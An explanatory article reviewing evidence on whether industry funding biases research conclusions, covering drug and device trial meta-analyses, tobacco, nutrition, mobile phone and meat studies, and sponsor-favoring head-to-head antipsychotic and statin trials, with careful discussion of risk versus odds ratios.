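# Does industry sponsorship bias research conclusions? The evidence, and how far it applies to AI evaluations

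## Reviews that compare industry-funded drug and device studies with others

A study is industry-sponsored when a company with a stake in the result pays for it or supplies the product being studied. In the United States, about 70% of the money for drug trials comes from industry, according to *Associations between industry involvement and study characteristics*. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have compared company-funded studies with those funded by governments, charities and universities. In medicine, the company-funded studies favor the product more often. This association is called the funding effect, whatever its cause. Sponsorship bias is the part of the funding effect that comes from the sponsor's influence on the research rather than from the product's merits. These comparisons measure the funding effect directly, but researchers can only infer sponsorship bias from them.

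### How a funding comparison works

These reviews are modeled on clinical trials. In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, Sismondo (2021) describes industry funding as taking the place of the treatment, and the integrity of medical research as taking the place of the patient's health. Reviewers pick a group of treatments, such as cholesterol drugs, and search for trials of them, usually in journals and sometimes among conference abstracts. They use the trials' funding statements to sort them into company-funded and other. They then judge whether each trial's outcome favors the product, and compare the share of favorable trials in the two groups. Hundreds of such comparisons exist. A larger review can average their ratios in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise comparisons.

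Deciding what counts as "favorable" takes considerable judgment. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* (van Lent, Overbeke and Out, 2013) examined 472 drug-trial manuscripts from eight medical journals and found that earlier researchers had defined the term inconsistently. Some coded the result for the primary outcome, the measure chosen in advance to test the treatment. Others coded whether the authors recommended the drug in the conclusion section.

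Van Lent and colleagues, one of whom worked for the drug maker Teva, proposed fixed rules for classifying trials as positive or negative. A trial counts as positive if the primary outcome favors the test drug by a statistically significant margin, one that chance alone would seldom produce. It counts as negative if the difference is not significant or favors the treatment the drug is compared with. A non-inferiority trial, which aims to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an old one, counts as positive if it succeeds. If a trial names two primary outcomes, both must favor the drug. Doubtful cases count as negative unless the overall tone of the conclusion favors the drug.

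Any of these rules can change the final ratio. A company that runs many non-inferiority trials will have more results counted as favorable if reviewers accept "no worse" than if they require superiority. Statistical significance also depends on the number of patients, so a large trial and a small one can find the same benefit and be coded differently.

Reviewers also need rules for classifying funding. Some count a trial as industry-sponsored only if a company paid for it, while others add trials that received free drugs or had a company employee as an author. Van Lent and colleagues use a separate class, "industry-supported", for trials that received free drugs, or money without reported company involvement. They reserve "industry-sponsored" mainly for trials in which the company was the formal sponsor, or paid and also took part in the design, conduct, analysis, writing or decision to publish.

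The choice of ratio also affects how large the difference between groups appears. A risk ratio divides the share of favorable trials in one group by the share in the other. An odds ratio divides the odds, meaning the number of favorable trials for each unfavorable one, and is much larger than the risk ratio when favorable trials are common. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding favored the sponsor's treatment (92%), compared with 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80%). The odds ratio for these trials is 2.9, and the risk ratio is 1.15.

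### The 2003 syntheses and the Cochrane review

Two teams published the first major syntheses in 2003. Bekelman, Li and Gross reviewed financial conflicts of interest across biomedical research and combined eight analyses of sponsorship and outcome. They found a statistically significant association between industry sponsorship and pro-industry conclusions, as *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts. Lexchin, Bero, Djulbegovic and Clark reviewed drug research and found that company-funded studies were less likely to be published, and that the published ones were more likely to favor the sponsor.

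The claim, still repeated, that company-funded studies are four times more likely than others to favor the drug usually makes sense only as an odds ratio. If 60% of independent trials favor the drug, four times that share would be 240%, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds by four, from 1.5 to 6, raises the share from 60% to about 86%. That is a large gap, but the risk ratio, which compares the shares directly, is about 1.4.

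The standard reference since then has been a review from Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes, Schroll and Bero published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017, updating a 2012 version. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the international guideline on reporting randomized trials (which assign patients to treatments by chance), still takes its headline figure from the review. According to Sismondo, the review included 75 comparisons covering more than 8,000 trials. Company-funded studies more often had favorable efficacy results (risk ratio 1.27) and favorable overall conclusions (risk ratio 1.34). The 95% confidence interval for conclusions, roughly the range of values that fit the data, is 1.19 to 1.51. A ratio of 1.34 means that if 60 of every 100 independent trials reach favorable conclusions, about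 80 of every 100 company-funded trials do.

Later accounts give different intervals for the 1.27 estimate. Sismondo gives 1.17 to 1.51, and *Associations between industry involvement and study characteristics* gives 1.21 to 1.44. Neither looks right, because the estimate of a ratio is normally at the geometric mean of its interval's endpoints, which would be 1.33 or 1.32 here. The point estimate is therefore safer to quote than either interval.

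Lundh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in results on harms between company-funded and other studies. This is weak evidence that there is no difference, because a significance test can easily miss a real one when the data are few or scattered.

They also compared the two groups' risk of bias, using the standard checklist of flaws that can distort a trial. Company-funded trials did no worse on generating the random sequence, allocation concealment (keeping staff from knowing which treatment the next patient will get), follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes. They did better on blinding, which keeps patients and staff from knowing who received what. *Methodological Quality and Risk of Bias Assessment of Cardiovascular Disease Research* reports a similar pattern in heart-disease trials from 2017. Allocation concealment was rated well in 85% of the company-funded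 trials and 64% of the others, and blinding in 66% and 43%. Overall risk of bias did not clearly differ. So careless trial conduct, as far as the checklist can detect it, does not explain the funding effect well.

Lundh and colleagues concluded that an industry bias exists which the usual checklist cannot explain. Sismondo, a co-author of the 2012 version, goes further. Non-industry funding has no reason to push results in any consistent direction, so on this argument one can only conclude that industry funding biases trials. I̶t̶ 

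does not follow from the comparison alone. Companies might also test products that are more likely to work, a possibility with a dispute of its own.

Industry-funded studies can also report less favorable results than other studies but draw more favorable conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) examined 63 animal studies of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. Company-funded studies had favorable results less often than the others (risk ratio 0.74, interval 0.44 to 1.23), and they measured much smaller benefits. Yet 18 of 19 company-funded studies concluded in favor of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company gains from caution at this stage, since an overrated drug leads to expensive human trials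 that fail. This explanation is plausible but untested, and only three of the 63 studies had purely industry funding. Still, the case shows that a larger effect is not always in a sponsor's interest.

### Comparing trials of the same treatment

Companies and public funders test different drugs, in different patients, against different comparators (the treatments a drug is compared with), and any of these differences can change how often trials succeed. Meta-epidemiology reduces this problem by using existing meta-analyses, each of which gathers trials that address a similar question. For each meta-analysis, researchers divide the odds ratio for the treatment's effect in the company-funded trials by the odds ratio in the other trials. They then average these ratios across all the meta-analyses. An average below 1 means that the company-funded trials show larger benefits.

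*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies of this kind, with 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. The average was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), an exaggeration of about 5% that chance could explain.

In a preplanned analysis, the team separated the eight studies by how they classified trials. Studies that classified trials only by who paid for them gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), which shows no sign of exaggeration. Studies that classified trials by how likely the funder was to have influenced them gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of 12%. Nejstgaard and colleagues note that their overall result differs from earlier findings and needs confirmation.

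These results differ from the Cochrane figures partly because the two methods measure different things. Lundh and colleagues counted favorable findings, while the meta-epidemiological studies measured the size of the benefit. If company-funded trials are larger, they will reach statistical significance more often even when the benefit is the same. Matching also removes from the comparison some of what a sponsor can influence. A company that picks a weak comparator may improve its chance of a favorable result, but a meta-analysis that includes only trials with that comparator will not detect the advantage.

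*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reviewed trials of biologic drugs, which manufacturers make from living cells. The primary outcome was positive in 85% of company-funded trials and 67% of the others. The gap was smaller within each type of comparison, at 85% and 71% among trials against an active treatment, and 89% and 80% among trials against placebo or no treatment. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but each subgroup also had fewer trials, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

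The distinction between funding and influence is hard to apply, although it has the appeal of locating the problem in what the sponsor does rather than in the money. In a survey that *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites, covering 200 fully industry-funded trials, funders had taken part in the design of 87% of the trials, the analysis of 73% and the reporting of 87%, according to their authors. If influence is this common, studies that record only who paid should detect much of its effect, but the eight studies did not. The two sets of studies may differ in some other way, or the 12% may be partly due to chance.

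A larger project should help to settle this. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes COMFIT, which merges 17 meta-epidemiological studies into a database of 554 meta-analyses with 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of the largest of the 17 studies gave a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), an exaggeration of about 10%. That analysis used about a fifth of the data and was not the project's primary analysis.

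### Authors with company ties

An author's financial ties are separate from a study's funding. For example, a researcher who holds shares in a drug company can run a government-funded trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a study of 190 randomized trials in which financial ties were associated with positive outcomes, with an odds ratio of 3.23 (1.7 to 6.1), or 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7) after adjustment for who funded the trial. An author's ties therefore help predict a trial's outcome even when its funding source is known. The association doesn't show whether the tie or the author's favorable view of the product came first, because companies may seek out researchers who already think well of it.

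*Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* examined trials of the diabetes drugs pioglitazone and rosiglitazone. Favorable results and conclusions were more common when the corresponding author had financial ties to the study's sponsor. Results were less favorable when the sponsor was a competitor. Sismondo also cites evidence that financial conflicts of interest on the committees that write clinical guidelines tend to produce recommendations in favor of the companies involved.

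Author ties are even harder to classify than funding. A systematic review in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* compared authors' declarations with payment databases, and in the median study 81% of authors had disclosures that did not match. Another study found undisclosed conflicts for 30% of authors of non-industry trials and 50% of authors of industry-funded ones. So a comparison of "conflicted" with "unconflicted" authors puts many people in the wrong group.

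### Weak points of the method

Undisclosed funding is the most basic problem. In COMFIT, 35% of the trials reported no funding source. *Quality, scope and reporting standards of randomised controlled trials* found the same omission in 55% of 752 Irish trials, and in 35% of those from 2013 to 2018. Funding statements can also be misleading. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes a check of 54 trials that declared only not-for-profit funding, which found undisclosed for-profit funding in 26. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guideline for trial protocols, cites a review of five studies that compared the funding in protocols or registries with the funding in the final publications and found a median discrepancy rate of 45%.

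If some trials classed as independent had undisclosed company funding, the funding effect would normally look smaller than it is. Suppose that 80% of company-funded trials and 60% of truly independent ones are favorable, a ratio of 1.33. If half of the trials classed as independent had company funding and were favorable 80% of the time, 70% of that group would be favorable overall, and the ratio would fall to 1.14.

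Reviews differ in how they treat studies whose funding is unknown. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a review of cost-effectiveness studies, counts them as non-industry. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, which covers trials of infant formula with added probiotics and similar ingredients, includes a second analysis that moves them to the industry group, with no change in the result. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which covers reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, describes a plan to exclude them and recalculate.

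*Sponsorship bias and quality of randomised controlled trials in veterinary medicine* treats trials with no declared funding source as a separate group. Positive outcomes made up 57% of the total in trials with drug-company involvement, 35% in trials with other declared funding and 29% in trials with no declared source. The undeclared trials had results similar to the independent ones, so hidden company money probably did not shrink the gap between company-funded and other trials much in that field.

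The size of the funding effect varies between fields, partly because reviewers chose to count different things. Each ratio below is the first percentage divided by the second.

| What the reviewers counted | Company-funded | Other funding | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologic drugs: positive primary outcomes | 85% | 67% | 1.27 | *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* |
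| Infant formula: positive conclusions | 80% (32 of 40) | 64% (7 of 11) | 1.26 | *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* |
| Statins in animals: favorable conclusions | 95% (18 of 19) | 75% (21 of 28) | 1.26 | Krauth and colleagues |
| Cost-effectiveness of statins: favorable conclusions | 100% (54 of 54) | 63% (22 of 35) | 1.59 | *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention* |
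| Veterinary trials: positive outcomes | 57% | 35% | 1.63 | *Sponsorship bias and quality of randomised controlled trials in veterinary medicine* |

The infant formula review found no significant association between funding and conclusions, but this is weak evidence against a funding effect. Its ratio is about the same as the Cochrane figure for efficacy results, and with only 11 trials in the independent group, the review was unlikely to distinguish a difference of that size from chance. The veterinary figure is based on 960 outcomes from only 126 trials. Outcomes from the same trial tend to be correlated, so they provide less evidence than 960 independent outcomes would.

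Medical devices have received less attention than drugs, although the Cochrane review covers both. *Standalone interspinous process devices for lumbar spinal stenosis*, a review of spinal implants, cites a study of 100 randomized trials in leading orthopedic journals. About 85% of the company-funded trials favored the treatment, significantly more than among the other trials. Orthopedic trials cover operations and drugs as well as implants, so this is only indirect evidence about devices.

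Agreement between the big reviews is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lexchin and Bero worked on both the 2003 synthesis and the Cochrane review, and Lundh worked on both the Cochrane review and the 2023 meta-epidemiological review. Separate reviews can also include the same trials. Nejstgaard and colleagues removed overlapping meta-analyses and trials before analysis for COMFIT, but a reader who only compares published reviews cannot do this.

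Publication bias, the tendency for striking findings to be published more easily than dull ones, could affect this literature as it affects drug trials. Researchers who look for a funding effect have a hypothesis of their own, and a paper that finds no effect is less exciting. Some null and contrary findings do get published, including the infant formula and animal studies, but we can't tell from these how many others went unpublished. COMFIT partly avoids this problem because its team asked researchers for unpublished data and included studies that mainly examined other features of trials and recorded funding only to adjust for it. Whether those studies were published is unlikely to have depended on what they showed about sponsors.

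## The same comparison in tobacco, food and other industries

Researchers have made similar comparisons for tobacco, food and mobile phones. Most found a funding effect there too, and several of the gaps are much larger than in drug research. But while a drug company wants its trials to show a benefit, makers of cigarettes, soft drinks and phones usually want studies to show no harm, so a finding of no effect counts as favorable to them.

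### Reviews of the same evidence

The largest gap comes from research on passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published from 1980 to 1995, recording whether each one found passive smoking harmful and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Industry-affiliated authors wrote 29 of the 39 reviews that found no harm. According to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, 94% of the reviews by affiliated authors found no harm. These figures imply that affiliated authors wrote 31 of the reviews and others wrote 75, and that 10 of those 75 (13%) found no harm.

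The odds ratio was 88.4 after adjustment for other features of the articles. The BMJ item reported this as "88 times more likely", but one share is about 7 times the other. According to the item, three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding, so a comparison based on declared funding would have missed most of them.

Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias*, made the same comparison for research on sugary drinks and weight gain. They found 17 systematic reviews, one of which reached different conclusions for adults and children, giving 18 conclusions. Two researchers coded the conclusions without knowing about funding or conflicts of interest, and a third coded the ties to food companies. Of the six conclusions by authors with ties, five were that there was no clear link between the drinks and weight gain, compared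 with two of the other 12. The risk ratio is 5.00, with a very wide confidence interval (1.29 to 19.34).

Two of those five reviews have the same first author, so they are not fully independent evidence. On the other hand, the Institute for Public Health and Water Research funded the one review with ties that did find a link. If the institute's interest was in selling water, as its name suggests, that review also fits the pattern.

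Reviewers of the same question can draw on much the same published studies, so differences between the products tested can't explain gaps like these. The remaining explanations are which studies the reviewers included, how they interpreted them, and which reviewers the companies chose to support. Two of the meta-analyses of children's weight show how much interpretation matters. One, with money from the American Beverage Association, estimated that an extra serving of sugary drink raised body mass index (weight relative to height) by 0.03, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.07, and called the association near zero. The other, by researchers with no industry ties, estimated 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) and concluded that the drinks promote weight gain. It also had data on adults to support that conclusion, but the two estimates for children are statistically compatible.

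Sponsors sometimes intervene directly. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes how the tobacco company Philip Morris funded a review and got its author to soften the conclusion about secondhand smoke.

### Experiments and other individual studies

*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk published from 1999 to 2003. Two investigators coded each article's conclusion without seeing its authors, journal or sponsors, and another classified the sponsors. Only 111 articles declared any funding, and the main comparison used the 76 funded either entirely by industry or entirely by other sources. Of these, 35 were intervention studies, which gave people a drink or one of its components and measured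 the response. None of the industry-funded intervention studies reached an unfavorable conclusion, compared with 37% of the others. Across all types of article, the odds of a favorable rather than an unfavorable conclusion were 7.61 times as high with industry funding (confidence interval 1.27 to 45.73).

Lesser and colleagues also allowed for rivalry between sponsors, since a dairy group, for example, may gain from bad news about soft drinks. They counted one unfavorable article as a success for its sponsor because the sponsor was a competitor of the product. A reader responding to the BMJ's *Influential nutritional research often funded by industry, study finds* (2007) objected that Lesser and colleagues had raised but not tested the possibility that companies simply fund the research most likely to help them. The objection is fair and applies to most comparisons of individual studies.

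In mobile phone research, it is less clear whether the industry-funded or the independent studies were closer to the truth. *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 59 laboratory experiments that exposed volunteers to phone-type radiation and measured outcomes such as brain activity, hormones and memory. At least one statistically significant effect appeared in 4 of the 12 studies funded only by industry and in 9 of the 11 funded by public agencies or charities (odds ratio 0.11, interval 0.02 to 0.78). The industry-funded studies reported more outcomes, a median of 17.5 against 10, which made a significant result by chance more likely, yet a smaller share of them found one.

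The two groups of studies also differed in design. The antenna was next to the ear in a third of the industry-funded studies and nearly three quarters of the publicly funded ones. Median exposure was 180 minutes in the industry-funded studies and 20 minutes in the publicly funded ones. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the result, but Huss and colleagues had too few studies to adjust for more than one at a time.

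Van Nierop, Röösli and colleagues (2010), in *Source of funding in experimental studies of mobile phone use on health*, added 75 newer studies. The share of studies whose abstracts reported an effect had fallen from 63% to 36%, and the decline did not depend on who paid. Better equipment may be one reason, since earlier volunteers may have felt the phone's heat or heard it buzz, and so known when it was on. If so, some of the early effects were false alarms, and the industry-funded studies may have been nearer the truth. Huss and colleagues had already suggested that public funders may attract researchers who expect to find harm. A difference in results by funder shows that at least one group of studies is inaccurate or that the groups asked different questions, but it doesn't show which group to believe.

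In the newer studies the odds ratio for industry funding was 0.33, with an interval from 0.04 to 3.06. The published ratios imply that 1 of 9 industry-funded studies reported an effect, compared with 9 of 33 public ones. Two further studies had industry money, but a university acted as a "firewall" between the researchers and the sponsor. Van Nierop and colleagues counted these as mixed funding, and both reported effects. Counting them as industry-funded would have made the industry share 3 of 11, the same as the public share. These numbers are very small, and the two periods combined still show a gap after adjustment for publication year (0.20, interval 0.05 to 0.85). But the firewall cases fit the pattern that Nejstgaard and colleagues found in drug trials, where the funder's likely influence mattered more than who paid.

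One of two recent reviews on meat, by López-Moreno and colleagues (2025), collected clinical trials of unprocessed red meat and risk factors for heart disease. It classed a trial as industry-related if any author declared a tie to the red meat industry. *Industry-funding analysis of the week* (Nestle, 2025) reports that 66% of the 44 trials had such ties. Of the independent trials, 73% had unfavorable results and 27% neutral ones, according to *The Meat Industry's Secret Assault on Public Health*, which Butler wrote for the campaign group Viva!. DeSmog (2026) reports that industry-linked trials were four times more likely than independent ones to have favorable or neutral results. Four times 27% is 108%, so the figure must be rounded, and nearly all the industry-linked trials must have had favorable or neutral results.

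The second review, by Teimouri, Sievert, Hannah and colleagues, appeared online in May 2026, according to the Vegetarian Resource Group. It covered 500 studies of meat and health, 78 of them with industry ties. The odds ratio for a favorable conclusion was 16.4 (7.5 to 35.8), according to the abstract reproduced by TABLE. This is described in the abstract as "16 times more likely", which treats an odds ratio as a risk ratio, the same mistake as with passive smoking. Sentient Media reports that 75% of the industry-funded studies were favorable. Combined with the odds ratio, that implies that about 15% of the others were favorable, for a risk ratio of about 5. Only one industry-funded study linked meat to worse health. Almost a fifth of the studies gave no information about industry ties, according to DeSmog.

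### The pooled estimate for nutrition

The evidence for nutrition as a whole is weaker than these examples suggest. Chartres, Fabbri and Bero (2016), in *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies*, pooled eight comparisons (including those by Lesser and Bes-Rastrollo) covering 340 studies. Industry-sponsored studies reached favorable conclusions more often, with a risk ratio of 1.31, but the confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.72 includes 1, which would mean no difference. The estimate is close to the Cochrane figure for drugs and devices, but less precise. Only two of the comparisons they found had examined whether sponsorship was associated with statistically significant results, and neither found an association. The researchers concluded that their findings "suggest but do not establish" a link between sponsorship and favorable conclusions.

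The estimate also depends heavily on two comparisons that covered only review articles. Without them, it falls to 1.11 (0.92 to 1.34), according to *Reducing Bias in Public Health Guidelines* (Chartres, 2019), a thesis that includes the 2016 paper. The search ended in October 2015, so the estimate leaves out both meat reviews. Including them would probably raise it.

### Why the size varies

The risk ratios differ partly because their maximum possible values differ. No group of studies can be more than 100% favorable, so the maximum depends on the share of independent studies that are favorable. In research on genetically modified foods, that share is 76%, so the ratio can't exceed 1.31. The table compares each ratio with its maximum.

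| What the reviewers counted | Industry ties | Others | Risk ratio | Ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive smoking: reviews that found no harm | 94% | 13% | 7.0 | 7.5 | Barnes and Bero |
| Sugary drinks: review conclusions of no clear link to weight gain | 83% | 17% | 5.0 | 6.0 | Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues |
| Mobile phones: experiments with no significant effect | 67% | 18% | 3.7 | 5.5 | Huss and colleagues |
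| Soft drinks, juice and milk: intervention studies with favorable or neutral conclusions | 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 1.6 | Lesser and colleagues |
| Genetically modified foods: favorable conclusions | 100% | 76% | 1.3 | 1.3 | Chartres |

The two smallest ratios are as large as they could be, so ratios of 1.3 for drugs and 7 for passive smoking don't mean that tobacco money distorts research five times as much. The gap in percentage points also has a ceiling, but it is easier to compare. It is still much larger for tobacco, at about 80 points for passive smoking, compared with 24 for genetically modified foods and 18 for the biologic drugs in the previous section.

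One likely reason is how much the industry stood to lose. In 1978 the polling firm Roper warned the Tobacco Institute, the industry's American trade body, that concern about passive smoking was the most dangerous development yet for the industry's survival. Proof of harm would support smoking bans and hurt every brand. A failed drug trial hurts one product and may help competitors, who then have reason to publicize the failure. No cigarette company had a similar reason to publicize the harms of smoke. Meat research resembles tobacco research in this respect. Sentient Media reports that many of its sponsors are trade associations and marketing programs that promote meat in general.

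An inconclusive review can also be enough for an industry in this position, whereas a drug company usually needs a clear positive result. A report from the European Environment Agency, for example, describes the tobacco industry's main aim as generating controversy about the risks. Similarly, several of the industry-linked reviews of sugary drinks called the evidence inconclusive without claiming that the drinks were harmless. This explanation fits the pattern, but it is hard to test with only a handful of industries that differ in many other ways.

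How much freedom the methods leave authors probably matters too. Few of the passive smoking reviews were systematic, and only three of the 17 reviews on sugary drinks included a flowchart showing how studies were found and selected. Chartres also describes a meta-analysis of 88 studies of soft drinks, in which industry-funded studies found a much smaller effect on body weight than the others (0.02 against 0.10 on a standardized scale). There was no significant difference among the randomized trials alone. Stricter methods may narrow the gap, or there may have been too few trials to detect one.

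The pooled nutrition estimate shrinks without the two review-only comparisons, which also supports this explanation. But both comparisons concerned sugary drinks, a product under heavy attack, so the effect of article type can't be separated from the effect of the threat to the product. The red meat trials don't fit a simple version of the explanation, because they were experiments, which leave less room for interpretation than reviews do, and the gap was still very large. A trial's design can determine much of the outcome before anyone collects data. For example, beef will look better compared with another fatty meat than with beans, however carefully the researchers measure cholesterol.

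## Drug trials in which each sponsor's product beats its rival

A head-to-head trial compares two active drugs, often from competing companies. When both companies sponsor trials of the same pair, their findings can contradict each other. Comparing these trials can therefore test for sponsorship bias without assuming that publicly funded researchers are neutral.

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined head-to-head trials of second-generation antipsychotics, a group of schizophrenia drugs introduced in the 1990s. They found 42 reports, of which 33 had drug company funding. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors read the abstracts of 30 of these 33 reports, with drug names and doses masked, and judged which drug came out better. They agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 abstracts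 (90%) they chose the sponsor's drug.

The rating scale had no neutral midpoint, so an abstract that called the drugs about equal but mentioned a minor advantage for one counted as a win for that drug. Some of the 27 wins may therefore have been narrow. But if both makers tested each pair of drugs equally often and every verdict were correct, the sponsor's drug would win only half the time.

Heres and colleagues also looked at 21 reports on five pairs of drugs. Eighteen favored the sponsor's drug, and trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company sponsored them. None of the five pairs includes quetiapine, so the circle in the paper's title is a playful summary of these reversals rather than a literal result.

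### Why the verdicts conflict

If olanzapine is better overall than risperidone, and risperidone is better overall than quetiapine, then olanzapine must be better overall than quetiapine. The claim that quetiapine beats olanzapine contradicts this, so at least one of the three claims must be false as a general ranking, though logic alone can't show which.

All three trials could still have measured their patients accurately. Suppose that a full dose of olanzapine lowers a symptom score by 20 points, risperidone by 18 and quetiapine by 16, and that a low dose of any of them achieves 6 points less. If each company tests a full dose of its own drug against a low dose of its rival's, each company wins:

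| Who pays | Sponsor's drug, full dose | Rival drug, low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of olanzapine | Olanzapine: 20 | Risperidone: 12 |
| Maker of risperidone | Risperidone: 18 | Quetiapine: 10 |
| Maker of quetiapine | Quetiapine: 16 | Olanzapine: 14 |

Measuring different outcomes can have the same effect. Olanzapine could beat risperidone and risperidone could beat quetiapine on symptoms, while quetiapine beats olanzapine on weight gain. Enrolling different patients can too, for example if one trial includes many people who have already failed to improve on the rival drug. In each case the three findings are compatible if they are limited to particular doses, outcomes or patients, but they contradict each other when abstracts present them as claims about which drug is better.

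### Arthritis drugs, statins and other treatments

*A study of manufacturer-supported trials of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Rochon, Gurwitz and colleagues, 1994) had found a similar pattern for arthritis drugs. It reviewed trials published from 1987 to 1990, 56 of which had ties to a manufacturer. The manufacturer's drug was reported as superior in 29% of these, comparable in 71% and inferior in none. There were too few trials without such ties for a comparison. The comparable results are also less impressive than wins, because small trials often find no significant difference between two drugs, which are then reported as comparable.

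The largest estimates come from trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin with another statin or with a different type of drug. They defined the "test drug" as the newer statin, or as the only statin if the other drug was of a different type. They found no clear difference between the 95 trials with declared industry funding and the rest. Among those 95, when the test drug's maker was the funder, the odds of a favorable result were 20 times as high as when another company was (confidence interval 4.4 to 93), and the odds of a favorable conclusion were 35 times as high (7 to 168).

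If 10% of the other industry-funded trials favored the test drug, an odds ratio of 20 would raise the share to 69%. The ends of the confidence interval would give 33% and 91%, so the size of the effect is uncertain even though its direction is clear.

The first comparison probably missed the effect because it grouped rival companies together. Trials funded by one company favored the newer drug while those funded by another favored the older one, so the effects partly canceled out. Reviews that sort trials only into "industry" and "other" can therefore understate sponsorship effects in a competitive market.

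More than a third of the statin trials disclosed no funding source. Bero and colleagues calculated how those trials would have to have been funded to erase the difference between sponsors. The rival company would need to have secretly funded nearly all of the 29 with favorable conclusions, and the test drug's maker nearly all of the 45 without them, which is very unlikely.

*Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) covered medicine more broadly. It included 319 head-to-head trials with at least 100 participants, drawn from a random half of the trials published in 2011. Results favored the experimental treatment in 82% of the industry-funded trials and 63% of the others. The odds ratio was 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) after adjustment for design and sample size. The unadjusted risk ratio is 1.3, about the same as the Cochrane figure for drugs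 and devices.

The definition of "favorable" was generous, since a trial needed to succeed on only one of its main outcomes. It also referred to the experimental treatment, which is usually but not always the sponsor's product. Only three of the 182 industry-funded trials had funding from two companies whose own active drugs were being compared with each other. In nearly all the others, no rival company shared control of the design.

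### Doses and dose increases

A sponsor can make a rival drug look worse by giving too much of it. Studies in the mid-1990s found that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses cause more movement-related side effects without helping more. Yet Heres and colleagues found that competitors' trials often allowed 10 or 12 mg. Some of these trials didn't allow less than 4 mg, so doctors couldn't lower the dose further if side effects appeared. Trials by risperidone's maker used lower doses, such as 2 to 6 mg.

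Too low a dose makes the rival drug less effective. Several trials limited olanzapine to 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Others gave average clozapine doses below 400 mg to patients with treatment-resistant illness, although 600 or even 900 mg had worked well in such patients. Similarly, almost all of the 42 statin comparisons in a review cited by Bero and colleagues used doses that were not equivalent.

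The speed of dose increases also matters. Patients must start risperidone and clozapine gradually but can start olanzapine at an effective dose. In a short trial, increasing the rival drug's dose slowly leaves it less time to work, but increasing it quickly can cause more side effects. There may be no schedule that is fair to both drugs, and a sponsor can choose a schedule that favors its own.

Mismatched doses also occur without company funding. CATIE was an American antipsychotic trial funded by the National Institutes of Health, according to Patient Care's *old or new schizophrenia treatments modestly effective*. Olanzapine did relatively well, but MDedge's *CATIE’s surprises* reports that some critics attribute this to its higher dosing. Patients on olanzapine typically took about 20 mg, which is considered equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone, but those on ziprasidone took about 113 mg.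 One remedy Heres and colleagues propose is to ask the rival manufacturer for a suitable dose range and schedule before the trial starts.

### Comparators, outcomes and patients

The simplest way for a sponsor to get a favorable result is to compare its drug with a weak alternative. A placebo is the weakest, and a trial against one can show that a drug works but not that it is better than other treatments. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* (Lathyris, Patsopoulos and colleagues, 2010) examined 577 registered trials involving 15 companies and found that in 67% of them a single company owned every product tested. Even when a company compares its drug with a rival's active drug, it can choose an older one that its own is likely to beat.

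The choice of outcome can also decide the result. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial about weight gain when the sponsor's drug is already known to cause little and the rival drug a lot. The difference between the drugs is real, but there is little doubt about the result beforehand. This conflicts with equipoise, the principle that a trial should start from real uncertainty about which treatment is better.

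Measuring many outcomes gives a sponsor more chances to find a favorable result. Some antipsychotic trials used batteries of memory and attention tests without adjusting for the number of tests. If two equally good drugs are compared on ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the sponsor's drug will score significantly better on at least one by chance about 22% of the time.

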